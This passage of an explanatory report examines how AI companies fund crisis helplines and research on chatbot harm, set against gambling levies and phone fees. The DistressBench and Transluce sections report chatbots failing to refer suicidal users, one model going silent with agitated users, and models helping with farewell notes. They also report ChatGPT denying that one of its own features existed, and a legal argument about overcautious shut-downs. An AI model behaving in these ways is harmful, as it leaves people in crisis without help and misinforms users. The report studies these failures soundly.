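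Federal law allows states to spend the fee only on 988 services and improvements to them. States must also report what they collect to the Federal Communications Commission, which makes it harder to divert the money unnoticed. But a legislature could obey the spending rule and still leave the service no better off, for example by spending $18 million in fees on 988 while cutting the state's own grant to the crisis line by $18 million. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the line's total funding before and after the fee.

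The 988 fee also differs from the gambling levies because phone customers pay it, and phone companies did not cause the crises that callers describe. No company can present the fee as a gift, so it does little to help a business avoid regulation.

### Does a levy make services depend on gambling?

Dan Waugh of the consultancy Regulus Partners told SBC News that Britain's levy could undermine itself. If policy reduces gambling with licensed companies, the levy will raise less money. Because British rates are fixed percentages, a 10% fall in yield across the industry would cut the next year's levy by 10%. People already harmed by gambling would still need treatment, so charities funded by the levy could lose income before demand for their services fell. This gives them a financial reason to be wary of strict limits on gambling, even though no company can threaten their grants.

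Ordinary gambling taxes matter far more to the government as a whole than the levy does. In April 2026 Britain raised its duty on online gaming from 21% to 40%. Receipts reached £590 million in July, 108% more than a year earlier (Tupikova, 2026, *Remote Gaming Duty Receipts Doubled to £590m in July*). Companies pay this duty quarterly, so July was not a typical month, but it brought in about five times as much as the levy did in its whole first year. A finance minister who feared losing gambling revenue would do so even without a levy. Relying on this revenue also had not stopped ministers from imposing a cost that companies strongly disliked.

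New Zealand's formula protects services better because it starts with their cost. In the two-sector example, suppose forecast spending on the lottery fell from $2 billion to $1 billion while its share of the cost stayed at $15.6 million. Its levy rate would double to 1.56%, and the services would receive the same amount. If the forecast proved too high, the correction R would recover the shortfall in the next period. The formula works only while enough gambling remains to bear the higher rate, and ministers may refuse to raise the rate.

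In New Zealand, community grants create a stronger dependence on gambling revenue than the levy does. When people gamble less on machines, local groups lose money that the levy formula does not replace. A phone fee avoids this problem because its revenue depends on the number of phone lines, so a fall in suicidal distress would not reduce it.

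## AI: chatbot companies and crisis helplines

When someone tells a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide, the company that runs it can show them a helpline's number. The company can also pay a firm to keep the list of helplines accurate, or give money to the helplines. Company announcements often mention these measures together, but only the last pays for more people to answer calls. Referrals that bring callers but no money add to a helpline's costs.

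### ThroughLine's list of helplines

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, to direct users at risk to crisis support. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* reports that ThroughLine's network covers 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. When a chatbot detects signs of a crisis, it routes the user to ThroughLine, which finds an available service nearby with human staff. OpenAI confirmed the relationship to Reuters, while Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond. Google also names ThroughLine as a partner for the hotline links in its search results.

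To join ThroughLine's list, a helpline must be free, confidential, available without an appointment and answered by a person. ThroughLine scores each helpline on a nine-point system, collects details directly from it and keeps checking that its numbers and links work. This is useful because a number that doesn't work could harm someone in crisis, and one firm can check the list for many companies at once.

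ThroughLine's customers are the technology companies, which buy subscriptions. Its *Terms of Use* (2025) describe a service that it licenses to a "Platform Partner". On its public directory, Find A Helpline, ThroughLine says it helps platforms protect "their users and brand reputation". The venture capital firm Blackbird lists ThroughLine among its investments.

It is not clear whether any of the subscription money reaches the helplines. ThroughLine's account of how it selects and checks them does not mention payment, and neither does OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. OpenAI describes crisis lines as independent organisations that are "not affiliated with OpenAI". A helpline that takes no money from OpenAI can criticise it without risking a grant. But OpenAI tells users that crisis line staff cannot pass on feedback about its products, so a counsellor who hears that ChatGPT gave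 a caller dangerous advice has no way to report it through this arrangement.

Some helplines ask companies to pay. Crisis Text Line's *Become a Partner* tells American companies that corporate partners "help us pay for hard costs of running our service", and that the helpline supports their users in return. An AI developer could pay for referrals on similar terms.

### Google.org's $30 million

In April 2026, Google's charitable arm, Google.org, promised $30 million over three years for the helplines themselves. Google decides who receives the money and whether to renew it. Jones Bell and Richardson, who announced the pledge, said it would help hotlines increase their capacity, but did not name any recipients or explain how Google.org would choose them. Google does not appear to have published a list of recipients since.

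Google also announced $4 million for an expanded partnership with ReflexAI, but did not make clear whether this was part of the $30 million. ReflexAI will build Gemini into its training software, and Google staff will help to develop Prepare, a tool that lets staff and volunteers practise difficult conversations with simulated people. The first organisations due to receive this support, Erika's Lighthouse and Educators Thriving, are education groups rather than hotlines. Better training software could help helplines prepare volunteers faster. It would also make charities users of Google's model, which gives Google a commercial benefit that a plain cash grant would not.

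Google.org has announced other mental health grants since April, but they come from a separate fund and do not go to hotlines. Google's *Expanding our U.S. digital wellbeing fund* lists support for a new institute at the California Behavioral Health Association and for Mirror, a journaling app from the Child Mind Institute. Mirror will use Gemma, another Google model, to detect crises early and improve referrals. Active Minds, a youth mental health charity, received $5 million from Google.org to expand its programme to 100,000 students in 154 high schools.

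Google.org funded helpline work well before families began suing over chatbots. According to Google's *Meeting global mental health needs, with technology's help*, Google had given $2.7 million since 2019 to the Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for LGBTQ+ young people, and was adding $2 million. Google staff, including engineers, had helped the charity build a system to identify which people contacting it were at highest risk. The lawsuits therefore cannot explain all of Google's helpline funding, though they may have affected the size or timing of the 2026 pledge.

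### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature it had announced that February in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). An adult user names someone they know in advance, and ChatGPT notifies that person if it detects a serious safety risk. The feature is a change to the product rather than a payment to a service, but OpenAI introduced it by choice, and it protects only people who have set it up.

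Few people may know that Trusted Contact exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that Rhitu Chatterjee asked her editor and several other ChatGPT users about it, and none had received a message about it. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it either. When Chatterjee asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and it confirmed the feature's existence only after she insisted that it was part of ChatGPT.

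OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations. In text conversations, the company said, the chatbot "may" suggest setting up the feature when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, head of the nonprofit Now Matters Now, said that people in its support groups had wanted an option like this. OpenAI's help page recommends Now Matters Now to users, though that does not show a financial relationship between the two. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was not sure a chatbot could help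 them overcome that belief and reach out.

### How often chatbots refer people in crisis

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, reports new research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. The research appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI that tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. The user sent one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

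For each conversation, a clinician approved a list of requirements for a good reply, such as recognising the crisis or naming a suitable service. Each tested model replied to every conversation three times. Three AI models then judged by majority vote whether each reply met each requirement. On a sample of 75 conversations, these verdicts agreed with clinicians' judgements more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another.

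The models met every requirement for recognising the crisis in 36,337 replies. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), they missed at least one step the clinician had listed for getting the person to help. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

Some coverage overstated this result. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, wrote that in about 35% of conversations the models recognised that a user was suicidal and did not direct them to a hotline. But when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases, in which the models had missed a step, they found that the models named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% and offered no route to human help at any point in 5.5%. If that sample is typical, the models offered no route to help in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%).

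The 2% figure excludes conversations in which a model missed some part of the crisis. Judging by the number of tests, these made up about a third of all conversations, though some of the replies in them may still have mentioned a helpline. The conversations were also short and simulated, and the standards assumed American crisis services. Longer replies tended to score higher, partly because they had more room to meet each requirement. The study therefore gives better evidence about how models differ than about how many real users receive a referral.

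HealthDay's *companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* describes an earlier study in which general assistants gave referrals to specific resources in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for companion chatbots. A deal between ThroughLine and the largest developers does little for someone who confides in a companion app that doesn't show ThroughLine's list of helplines.

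### What the referrals could cost

More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, by NPR's estimate from data OpenAI released in autumn 2025. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them then contact a helpline. The example below assumes 1% do.

The 988 line seems to have no published cost per contact. The federal government had put about $1.6 billion into the line by July 2025. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats routed to crisis centres from July 2022 to September 2025. That works out at roughly $84 per contact.

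| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users who discuss suicide or self-harm each week | 1 million | NPR's estimate, rounded down |
| Share who then contact a helpline | 1% | Assumption |
| Contacts a year | 520,000 | 10,000 a week for 52 weeks |
| Cost per contact | $84 | Federal spending on 988 divided by contacts |
| Cost a year | About $44 million | 520,000 × $84 |
| Google.org's pledge per year | $10 million | Assumes $30 million spread evenly over three years |

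On these assumptions, Google.org's money would cover a little under a quarter of the cost. It would cover the whole cost if only about 0.23% of the users, or roughly 2,300 people a week, contacted a helpline. The estimate depends mostly on this percentage, which OpenAI could help to measure.

The cost per contact is also uncertain. The federal spending figure includes money for setting up 988, which makes the estimate too high, but leaves out state money, which makes it too low. New Zealand offers a rough comparison. Its government will give the helpline Youthline NZ$2 million over four years to answer about 4,400 more contacts (New Zealand Government, *Telehealth investment to deliver faster access to support*, 2026). That is about NZ$114 per contact if the 4,400 is a yearly figure, or about NZ$455 if it is the four-year total.

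The example compares one company's users with another company's gift, so it does not show what either company owes. Some of those users would have called a helpline anyway, and many live in countries where a call costs much less to answer. Even so, the sums are small relative to both the companies' size and public spending. In May 2026 the federal government awarded Vibrant $255 million to administer 988, according to HHS's *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million to Administer 988 Lifeline* (2026).

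### Whether chatbots have added to helplines' work

Demand for 988 is rising quickly. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* reports that contacts rose by 23% in the 2025 financial year. In March 2026, monthly contacts were still 15% higher than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

Neither figure shows how much of the increase comes from chatbots. The 988 number only came into use in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so contacts would probably have grown even without chatbots as people learned about it. Chatbot referrals could still account for part of the growth. If all 520,000 contacts in the example went to 988, they would add about 43,000 a month. That is about 7% of the line's recent monthly volume, which the news site Legis1 puts at 460,264 calls and 119,747 texts.

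The workload also depends on how people make contact. At one American provider, a call typically takes 15 minutes and a chat or text conversation takes 45, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 calls are rising*. People referred by a chatbot may prefer to keep typing. If so, each referral would take more of a counsellor's time than an average call.

Many helplines have little spare capacity. LAist's *With demand up and funding down, California suicide and crisis centers struggle* reports that 988 crisis centres in California, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based, are struggling to keep up with demand because they lack money. In New Zealand, where ThroughLine is based, Lifeline received NZ$1.2 million in July 2026 to keep its helpline running for a year, its first government funding in ten years (Lifeline, 2026).

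Better data would be fairly easy to collect. Companies could publish how often they show a helpline and how often users select it, and helplines could ask people how they found the number. But a click would not show that anyone got help. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line has said it is uncertain who follows through on a referral and whether the handoff works.

### Lawsuits and crisis protocols

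As companies have added these features, families have sued them. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI said a court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. In November, Bloomberg's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) described what is apparently the *Emma v. Google* case. The North Carolina parents say their daughter exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini on a school laptop, many about anxiety, depression and suicide methods.

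OpenAI faced legal pressure similar to Google's, but in its February update it announced changes to ChatGPT and no money for helplines. Lawsuits may push companies to take visible action on suicide, but not specifically to give grants.

Referring users is also becoming a legal duty. California's Companion Chatbot Law requires companies to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, such as directing users to crisis lines, before their chatbots may discuss mental health. Miers and Yeh, two critics of the law, describe this requirement in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. A second state has a similar requirement, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an article from a wellbeing app company.

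Crisis protocols regulate chatbot companies but rely on helplines to support the people referred to them. A company can meet a duty to refer people without funding the helpline. British gambling operators, by contrast, must now pay towards treatment.

Google.org's pledge could not have prevented California's law, which had already taken effect, but it might still weaken support for later laws. The clearest evidence would be a lawmaker citing the hotline money as a reason not to regulate chatbots, much as Britain's sports minister defended voluntary gambling donations in 2019. No lawmaker is known to have done so.

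### Whether liability would make chatbots worse

Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, argue that holding chatbot companies responsible for suicides could cost lives. Many people who would never call a crisis line will talk to a chatbot, because it is always available and they do not fear that it will judge them or send the police. Miers and Yeh cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide.

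No company can prevent every suicide among its users. Miers and Yeh expect that companies facing liability for any conversation later linked to a death will protect themselves with blunt responses. A company might show the 988 number at the first hint of sadness, or end the conversation. Some people would feel rejected and stop talking, or move to services with less oversight. Companies would also invest less in detecting suicide risk, because any new work on it could expose them to lawsuits. Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider shielding chatbot companies from liability, as American law shields websites from responsibility for much of what their users post.

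Elliot Taylor, ThroughLine's founder, shares part of this concern. He told Reuters that if an AI shuts down a conversation after someone discloses a crisis, "that person might still be without support". One model in the *DistressBench* tests had a badly aimed safeguard. It returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The study does not show whether fear of lawsuits contributed to this.

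Several facts count against the argument. Negligence law generally requires companies to take reasonable care, which is a lower standard than preventing every death. A company could also be sued for abruptly cutting off a suicidal user, so the blunt response does not always reduce its legal risk. A liability shield would protect careless companies as well as careful ones.

The predicted retreat has not happened among the leading models so far, even as lawsuits have mounted. Rein and colleagues found that models did not fall back on blanket refusals when users explicitly said they intended to harm themselves. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that in more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, newer models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most would still help with tasks such as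 farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that lawsuits and regulators' attention are pushing companies to prove that their chatbots are safe enough. This suggests that liability can encourage investment in safety, although models might have improved without it.

Miers and Yeh's warning applies best to a badly written rule, such as one that rewards companies for displaying a phone number regardless of what the user said. The Replika figure gives their warning less support because it comes from users' own accounts, has no comparison group, and does not show that liability would have taken away the help they reported.

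### What Samaritans and the Jed Foundation ask for

In their recommendations to governments and companies, two suicide prevention charities put rules for chatbots ahead of money for helplines. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by Samaritans, which runs Britain's best-known helpline, asks the government to bring all AI chatbots, including companion chatbots, under the Online Safety Act. The Act covers search engines and services where users interact with one another, and a minister has said some chatbots fall outside it. Samaritans also wants the regulator, Ofcom, to publish guidance for chatbots and to act against small but risky platforms. It asks the government to shorten waits for mental health care, because long waits lead people to use chatbots instead.

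Samaritans works with the companies it wants the government to regulate. Its Online Excellence Programme has advised a range of platforms on their chatbots and published guidelines for the industry. The charity's paper does not say who funded the programme. If technology companies did, the money has not stopped Samaritans from calling for stricter laws, but readers would need to know who the funders were to judge whether the money affected the advice.

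The Jed Foundation is an American charity that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults. Its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* asks companies not to offer emotionally responsive chatbots to anyone under 18, and calls on lawmakers to ban them for minors. The letter compares self-regulation by AI companies with the histories of tobacco and alcohol. It also calls on lawmakers to fund helplines for teenagers and their caregivers, but does not ask AI companies to pay for them.

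The foundation partly agrees with Miers and Yeh about referrals, since it considers disclaimers and redirects insufficient. It wants chatbots to connect people directly to a crisis service, help them plan how to stay safe and check on them one to three days later. But Boys Town, which runs a national hotline in the United States, argues that technology's role should end once it has pointed someone towards help.

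The foundation also calls for mandatory independent audits that disclose their funders, and asks companies to publish how often their chatbots connect users to 988. Helplines could use those counts to justify asking companies to pay for the contacts they send.

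## AI: company grants for research on chatbot harm

Besides referring users to helplines, OpenAI pays outside researchers to study how chatbots affect people. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it announced three programmes, on mental health, teenagers and children's safety, worth up to $9 million in total. Lawmakers are likely to use such studies when they decide whether to restrict chatbots, so OpenAI has an interest in what the researchers find.

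### OpenAI's three programmes

The first programme opened on 1 December 2025, when OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million. The application page, *AI and Mental Health Grant Program* (2025), set individual grants at $5,000 to $100,000. An internal panel chose the winners from more than 1,000 applications.

OpenAI's suggested topics included how people in different cultures express distress, whether safeguards cope with slang, and how a chatbot should speak to a grieving person. None covered whether chatbot use worsens people's mental health, though researchers could propose their own topics. Many of the suggested outputs, such as annotated examples and style guidelines, would help OpenAI improve ChatGPT. That could protect users, but lawmakers would not learn from it how many people chatbots harm.

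The September 2026 programme focuses more directly on effects. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for studies of 13- to 17-year-olds, with up to $1 million per project. The company invited research on how different patterns of use relate to teenagers' development, as well as on safeguards and policy.

The third sum is $2 million for a network of researchers within the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. OpenAI signed the coalition's charter at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026 and promised the network the money, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the coalition as a project of the UN children's agency, France, Spain and other partners.

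| | Mental health | Teenagers | Children's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Total | Up to $2 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| Size of each grant | $5,000 to $100,000 | Up to $1 million | Not announced |
| Who picks the projects | Internal panel | Internal experts and advisors | Not announced by OpenAI |
| Who owns the results | Not stated | Not stated; recipients may have to sign a further agreement | Teams control their conclusions; ownership not announced |
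| Negative findings | No published rule | Researchers may publish but need not | The network will publish them |
| Usage data from OpenAI | None offered | None offered | None announced |

The money for the first two programmes comes directly from OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT, not from the separate OpenAI Foundation. The company's own panels award the grants, whereas even the Council for Tobacco Research had a board of outside scientists rate its ordinary applications. The panel for the teenage programme includes advisors, but OpenAI did not name them or say whether they are independent.

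OpenAI's criteria for the teenage programme partly address the concern that it will favour research convenient to the company. Reviewers are to consider whether a project would produce reliable findings, even if those findings reflected badly on AI companies. They may also give preference to studies of ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI is not trying to keep researchers away from its product. But they are also to consider how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda, so the company's priorities can still influence what outsiders study.

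OpenAI strongly encourages these researchers to publish but does not require it. They must send the company an interim update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report. OpenAI could therefore learn of a worrying result that never becomes public, and a researcher hoping for another grant might prefer not to publish such a result. The published terms do not let OpenAI block a paper, but recipients may have to sign a further agreement, which could add conditions on ownership or on review before publication.

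SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical blog post, points out that OpenAI does not require researchers to register their plans in advance. Registration makes it harder to change a study's main outcome after seeing the data. The post also argues that the deadline for the interim update rules out long studies, because OpenAI was not due to notify winners until mid-November. This objection is weaker, since the update can report progress and applicants propose their own completion dates.

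OpenAI says that research teams in the children's network will keep control of their conclusions and that findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. This is a firmer commitment than either earlier programme contains. The contents list of *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (Élysée, 2026), the charter as published by the French presidency, includes one annex on how the research programme is organised and another on evaluation methods and the communication of results. A network can keep a donor away from the scientists if it separates them before anyone decides on the studies. In the US drinking trial, the foundation became involved after the drinks companies had discussed the design.

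OpenAI's contribution to the network will pay for shared tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. Such tools can influence research for years. For example, if a standard questionnaire has no questions about dependence on chatbots, the studies that use it will not detect that dependence.

OpenAI also gives smaller sums to organisations that work with young people. Its *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026) offered €500,000 to charities and research bodies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Elsewhere, it lists support for an Italian mental health platform for teenagers and for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which develops policy proposals on checking users' ages. Lawmakers are debating age checks, so that grant bears more directly on regulation than a grant to study slang would.

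### The grantwashing charge

Two and a half weeks after the first programme opened, Matias and Epps (2025), two academics who study technology and its effects on people, accused OpenAI of "grantwashing" in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*. They use the word for a company giving a pittance to research while withholding the information and resources the research needs to be effective.

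They first complained that the grants were too small. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's maximum. They argued that good research on mental health harms needs a series of studies, large samples, access to patients and support for participants at risk. They predicted that underfunded studies would be inconclusive and would leave other scientists to clear up the confusion.

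Small studies can easily miss rare harms. Suppose, for example, that 2% of teenagers who use chatbots lightly develop a serious problem within a year, compared with 3% of heavy users. A study would need about 3,800 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A grant of $100,000 would provide about $13 per person to recruit them, obtain consent and follow them for a year. A study with 500 in each group might be affordable, but its chance of detecting the difference would be only about one in six. If it detected none, a company could report that researchers had found no significant effect.

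The complaint about grant size is weaker for the work OpenAI mainly asked for in December. A team can collect examples of slang for suicide, or interview people who have used chatbots in a crisis, for much less than a clinical study costs. The results can still be useful, so Matias and Epps were wrong to treat inconclusive results as inevitable. The September programme also raised the maximum grant to $1 million, about one and a half times the median they cited. In the example, that is $131 per person, though $5 million would fund only five projects of that size.

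OpenAI has not answered the complaint about data in the same way. Matias and Epps argued that the company was withholding the records that would help scientists most, those showing how its systems work and how people use them. They proposed giving researchers access under a scheme that protects users' privacy. Nine months later, the terms of the teenage programme still offered no such access and required applicants to show that they could reach the people they planned to study.

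Matias and Epps also objected to the timing. The December programme came a week after OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that the company was not to blame for the death of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT. OpenAI may have meant the grants to improve its reputation during the case. But the company has faced lawsuits or regulatory inquiries for most of the time since August 2025, so almost any announcement would have come soon after a legal event.

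OpenAI began to release ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental notifications and other restrictions, on 18 August 2026, three weeks before it invited applications for its grants for research on teenagers. SmarterArticles objects that OpenAI is paying to find out whether a product is safe after teenagers have started using it. But teenagers were already using ChatGPT, so delaying the restrictions until the research was finished could have left them less protected.

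The third pledge came as President Macron was calling for a ban on AI that poses a risk to children, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). When it announced the money, OpenAI also supported enforceable laws with age-appropriate safeguards by default, regular risk assessments and "meaningful accountability", but wanted them to preserve young people's access to AI. OpenAI was therefore not offering research as a substitute for all regulation, though it may prefer these rules to a ban. Finnish gambling companies likewise opposed strict rules mostly by proposing other rules.

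Matias and Epps expected the grants to do harm beyond the funded studies. In their own research, families who blamed technology companies for a death refused to talk to scientists who took those companies' money. A researcher who accepted a small grant could therefore lose access to the people who know most about the harm, even if OpenAI never interfered with the work. Judges and lawmakers might also distrust such scientists as expert witnesses.

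They cite as a precedent the grants of $50,000 that Meta announced in 2019 for six scientists studying Instagram and well-being. A court in Washington, D.C. later found that Meta's leaders had pressed its own researchers to change their work to limit the company's legal liability. The Meta case is evidence that a company can support outside science while interfering with its internal research, but not that OpenAI has done so.

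Matias and Epps also claim that such grants substitute for regulation, because policymakers drop their demands when the industry appears to be regulating itself. They say the method "works every time". Later events in the United States do not fit so strong a claim. In April 2026, five months after the first programme opened, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced a bill to bar companion chatbots for under-18s, SmarterArticles reports. The full Senate had not voted on it by October, and no public evidence connects the delay with OpenAI's grants.

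Defenders of the grants can argue that public funders were not paying for this work. More than 1,000 teams competed for enough money to fund 20 projects at the maximum size, which gives the argument some support. But researchers apply wherever money is available, so the number of applications does not show that public agencies had turned these teams down. Even if they had, the lack of public money would be a reason for researchers to accept OpenAI's grants, but it would not be a reason for OpenAI to choose the projects or withhold its data.

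Matias and Epps wanted AI companies to give much more money and have less control over it. They proposed that companies give 3–5% of their annual research budgets to independent safety science, as the Human Genome Project did for research on the ethics of genetics. OpenAI's three programmes total about $9 million, which would be 3% of a $300 million research budget, but OpenAI spends billions of dollars a year on research. A fixed share would make it harder for a company to cut funding after an unwelcome finding, but someone independent would still have to distribute the money.

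### What studies of industry ties have measured

Critics compared technology companies' research funding with the tobacco industry's well before OpenAI's grants. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that both industries used academic funding to look responsible, influence universities and the questions researchers asked, and find sympathetic experts. However, similar strategies do not prove that the funding had similar results.

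*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, a 2025 perspective article, argues that technology companies control the data that researchers need as well as much of the funding. Scientists could link smoking with cancer without cigarette makers' records, but they often cannot observe what happens on a private platform. The article discusses how influence could work and does not measure bias in published studies.

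*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) measured how common industry ties were among 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. An article had a tie if any author had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. The researchers found ties in public data and checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

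They found ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified a tie from the published text of only 20%. Among 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one. Most authors had no tie, and the top 10% accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

Of 80 academic editors, 34% also had a tie, as did about 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This figure is less certain than the 49%, because they assumed that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named.

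The definition of a tie is broad. A scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as tied when studying Facebook, although Microsoft may have had no interest in the result. But public data also miss many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found public records captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

The study's closest evidence of research capture is that ties to the companies were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern would fit companies directing attention towards users, but researchers who study users may also have more reason to work with companies. In mental health, the topic closest to chatbot harm, ties were about as common as in the whole sample. The study did not test whether authors with ties reached conclusions that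 favoured the companies.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, identifying company funding mainly from the acknowledgements. The company-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers were also somewhat more likely to cite one another.

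Company-funded work gets more attention, but these numbers don't establish that it is biased. Companies may choose the strongest research groups or give them computing power that makes better work possible. Most of the papers are about building AI, and the data end in the year ChatGPT appeared. Gnewuch and Ruas found that public and non-profit bodies funded 51% of the papers, about five times as many as companies did. So there is public money for AI research, though little of it may go to studies of chatbot users' health.

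Neither study is comparable to Barnes and Bero's work on passive smoking, which showed that reviewers with tobacco ties were far more likely to find no harm. A similar test for chatbots would compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent studies of the same question. Few such studies exist yet, since OpenAI chose its first grant winners only in January 2026.

### Why usage data may matter more than money

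A researcher whom OpenAI turns down for a grant can apply to a government, a foundation or another company, but only OpenAI holds its records of ChatGPT use. NPR could estimate how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT only because OpenAI chose to release some figures.

Better data can also help a study more than a larger budget. The study in the earlier example needed 3,800 teenagers in each group, assuming the researchers knew who used chatbots heavily. If they relied on teenagers' memories and put one in five of each group in the wrong category, the observed difference would shrink from 1 percentage point to 0.6, and they would need about 10,600 teenagers in each group. A $1 million grant would then provide $47 per person instead of $131, so accurate records would be worth nearly as much as tripling the grant.

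Without OpenAI's records, researchers can still test chatbots on simulated users, as *DistressBench* did, or study conversations that volunteers share. But simulations cannot show what happened to real people afterwards, and volunteers may differ from the people in the most trouble. OpenAI's records are also limited, because they show what someone typed but not whether that person later went to hospital. To study harm, scientists would need to combine usage records with medical information or repeated surveys.

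Privacy is a serious objection to sharing chat records. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some users are children. OpenAI could reduce the risk, though not remove it, by letting approved researchers analyse records on secure systems and take away only totals. But if OpenAI also decided who was approved, it could refuse a study that might embarrass it, as gambling operators could when researchers asked for betting records. Scientists who wanted to keep their access would then have a reason to avoid criticising the company, even if a public body funded their work.

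A legal right of access would take that decision away from the company. In December 2025, European regulators were still deciding whether OpenAI would face data access requirements under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Matias and Epps. American regulators can already demand some of this information. SmarterArticles reports that in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to supply statistics on sensitive conversations involving minors. Those orders don't give independent scientists access to the records.

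## AI: funds for displaced workers and community charities

AI developers have promised far more money for workers than for crisis lines or studies of chatbots. In June 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that controls OpenAI) backed RAISE US, a new organisation that tests ways to help Americans whose jobs AI changes or eliminates. Anthropic also announced a $200 million research fund that month. In October, Anthropic proposed putting 5% of its shares into a fund of its own, and the OpenAI Foundation named 163 charities that would share $50 million.

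| Fund | Size | Stage reached | Who chooses recipients | What funders can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE US | Over $735 million from all donors | Pledged over several years | RAISE US, with state governors | Whether to give again |
| Anthropic's research fund | $200 million | Pledged; open to applications since July | Anthropic; no outside panel named | Priorities and choice of projects |
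| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | Proposed; awaiting stockholders' approval in late October | Not announced | Recipients, form of giving, any further shares |
| OpenAI Foundation's charity grants | $50 million | Awarded in October | The foundation | Whether to hold another round |

### RAISE US

Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US with a goal of raising $1 billion. The Rockefeller Foundation's launch announcement, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), reports that they had pledges for more than half of that amount. Apple, AT&T, Google, Walmart and the Bezos family had joined by October, according to Allen's *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (2026). The group does not disclose individual gifts, so outsiders cannot tell how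 much it depends on AI developers.

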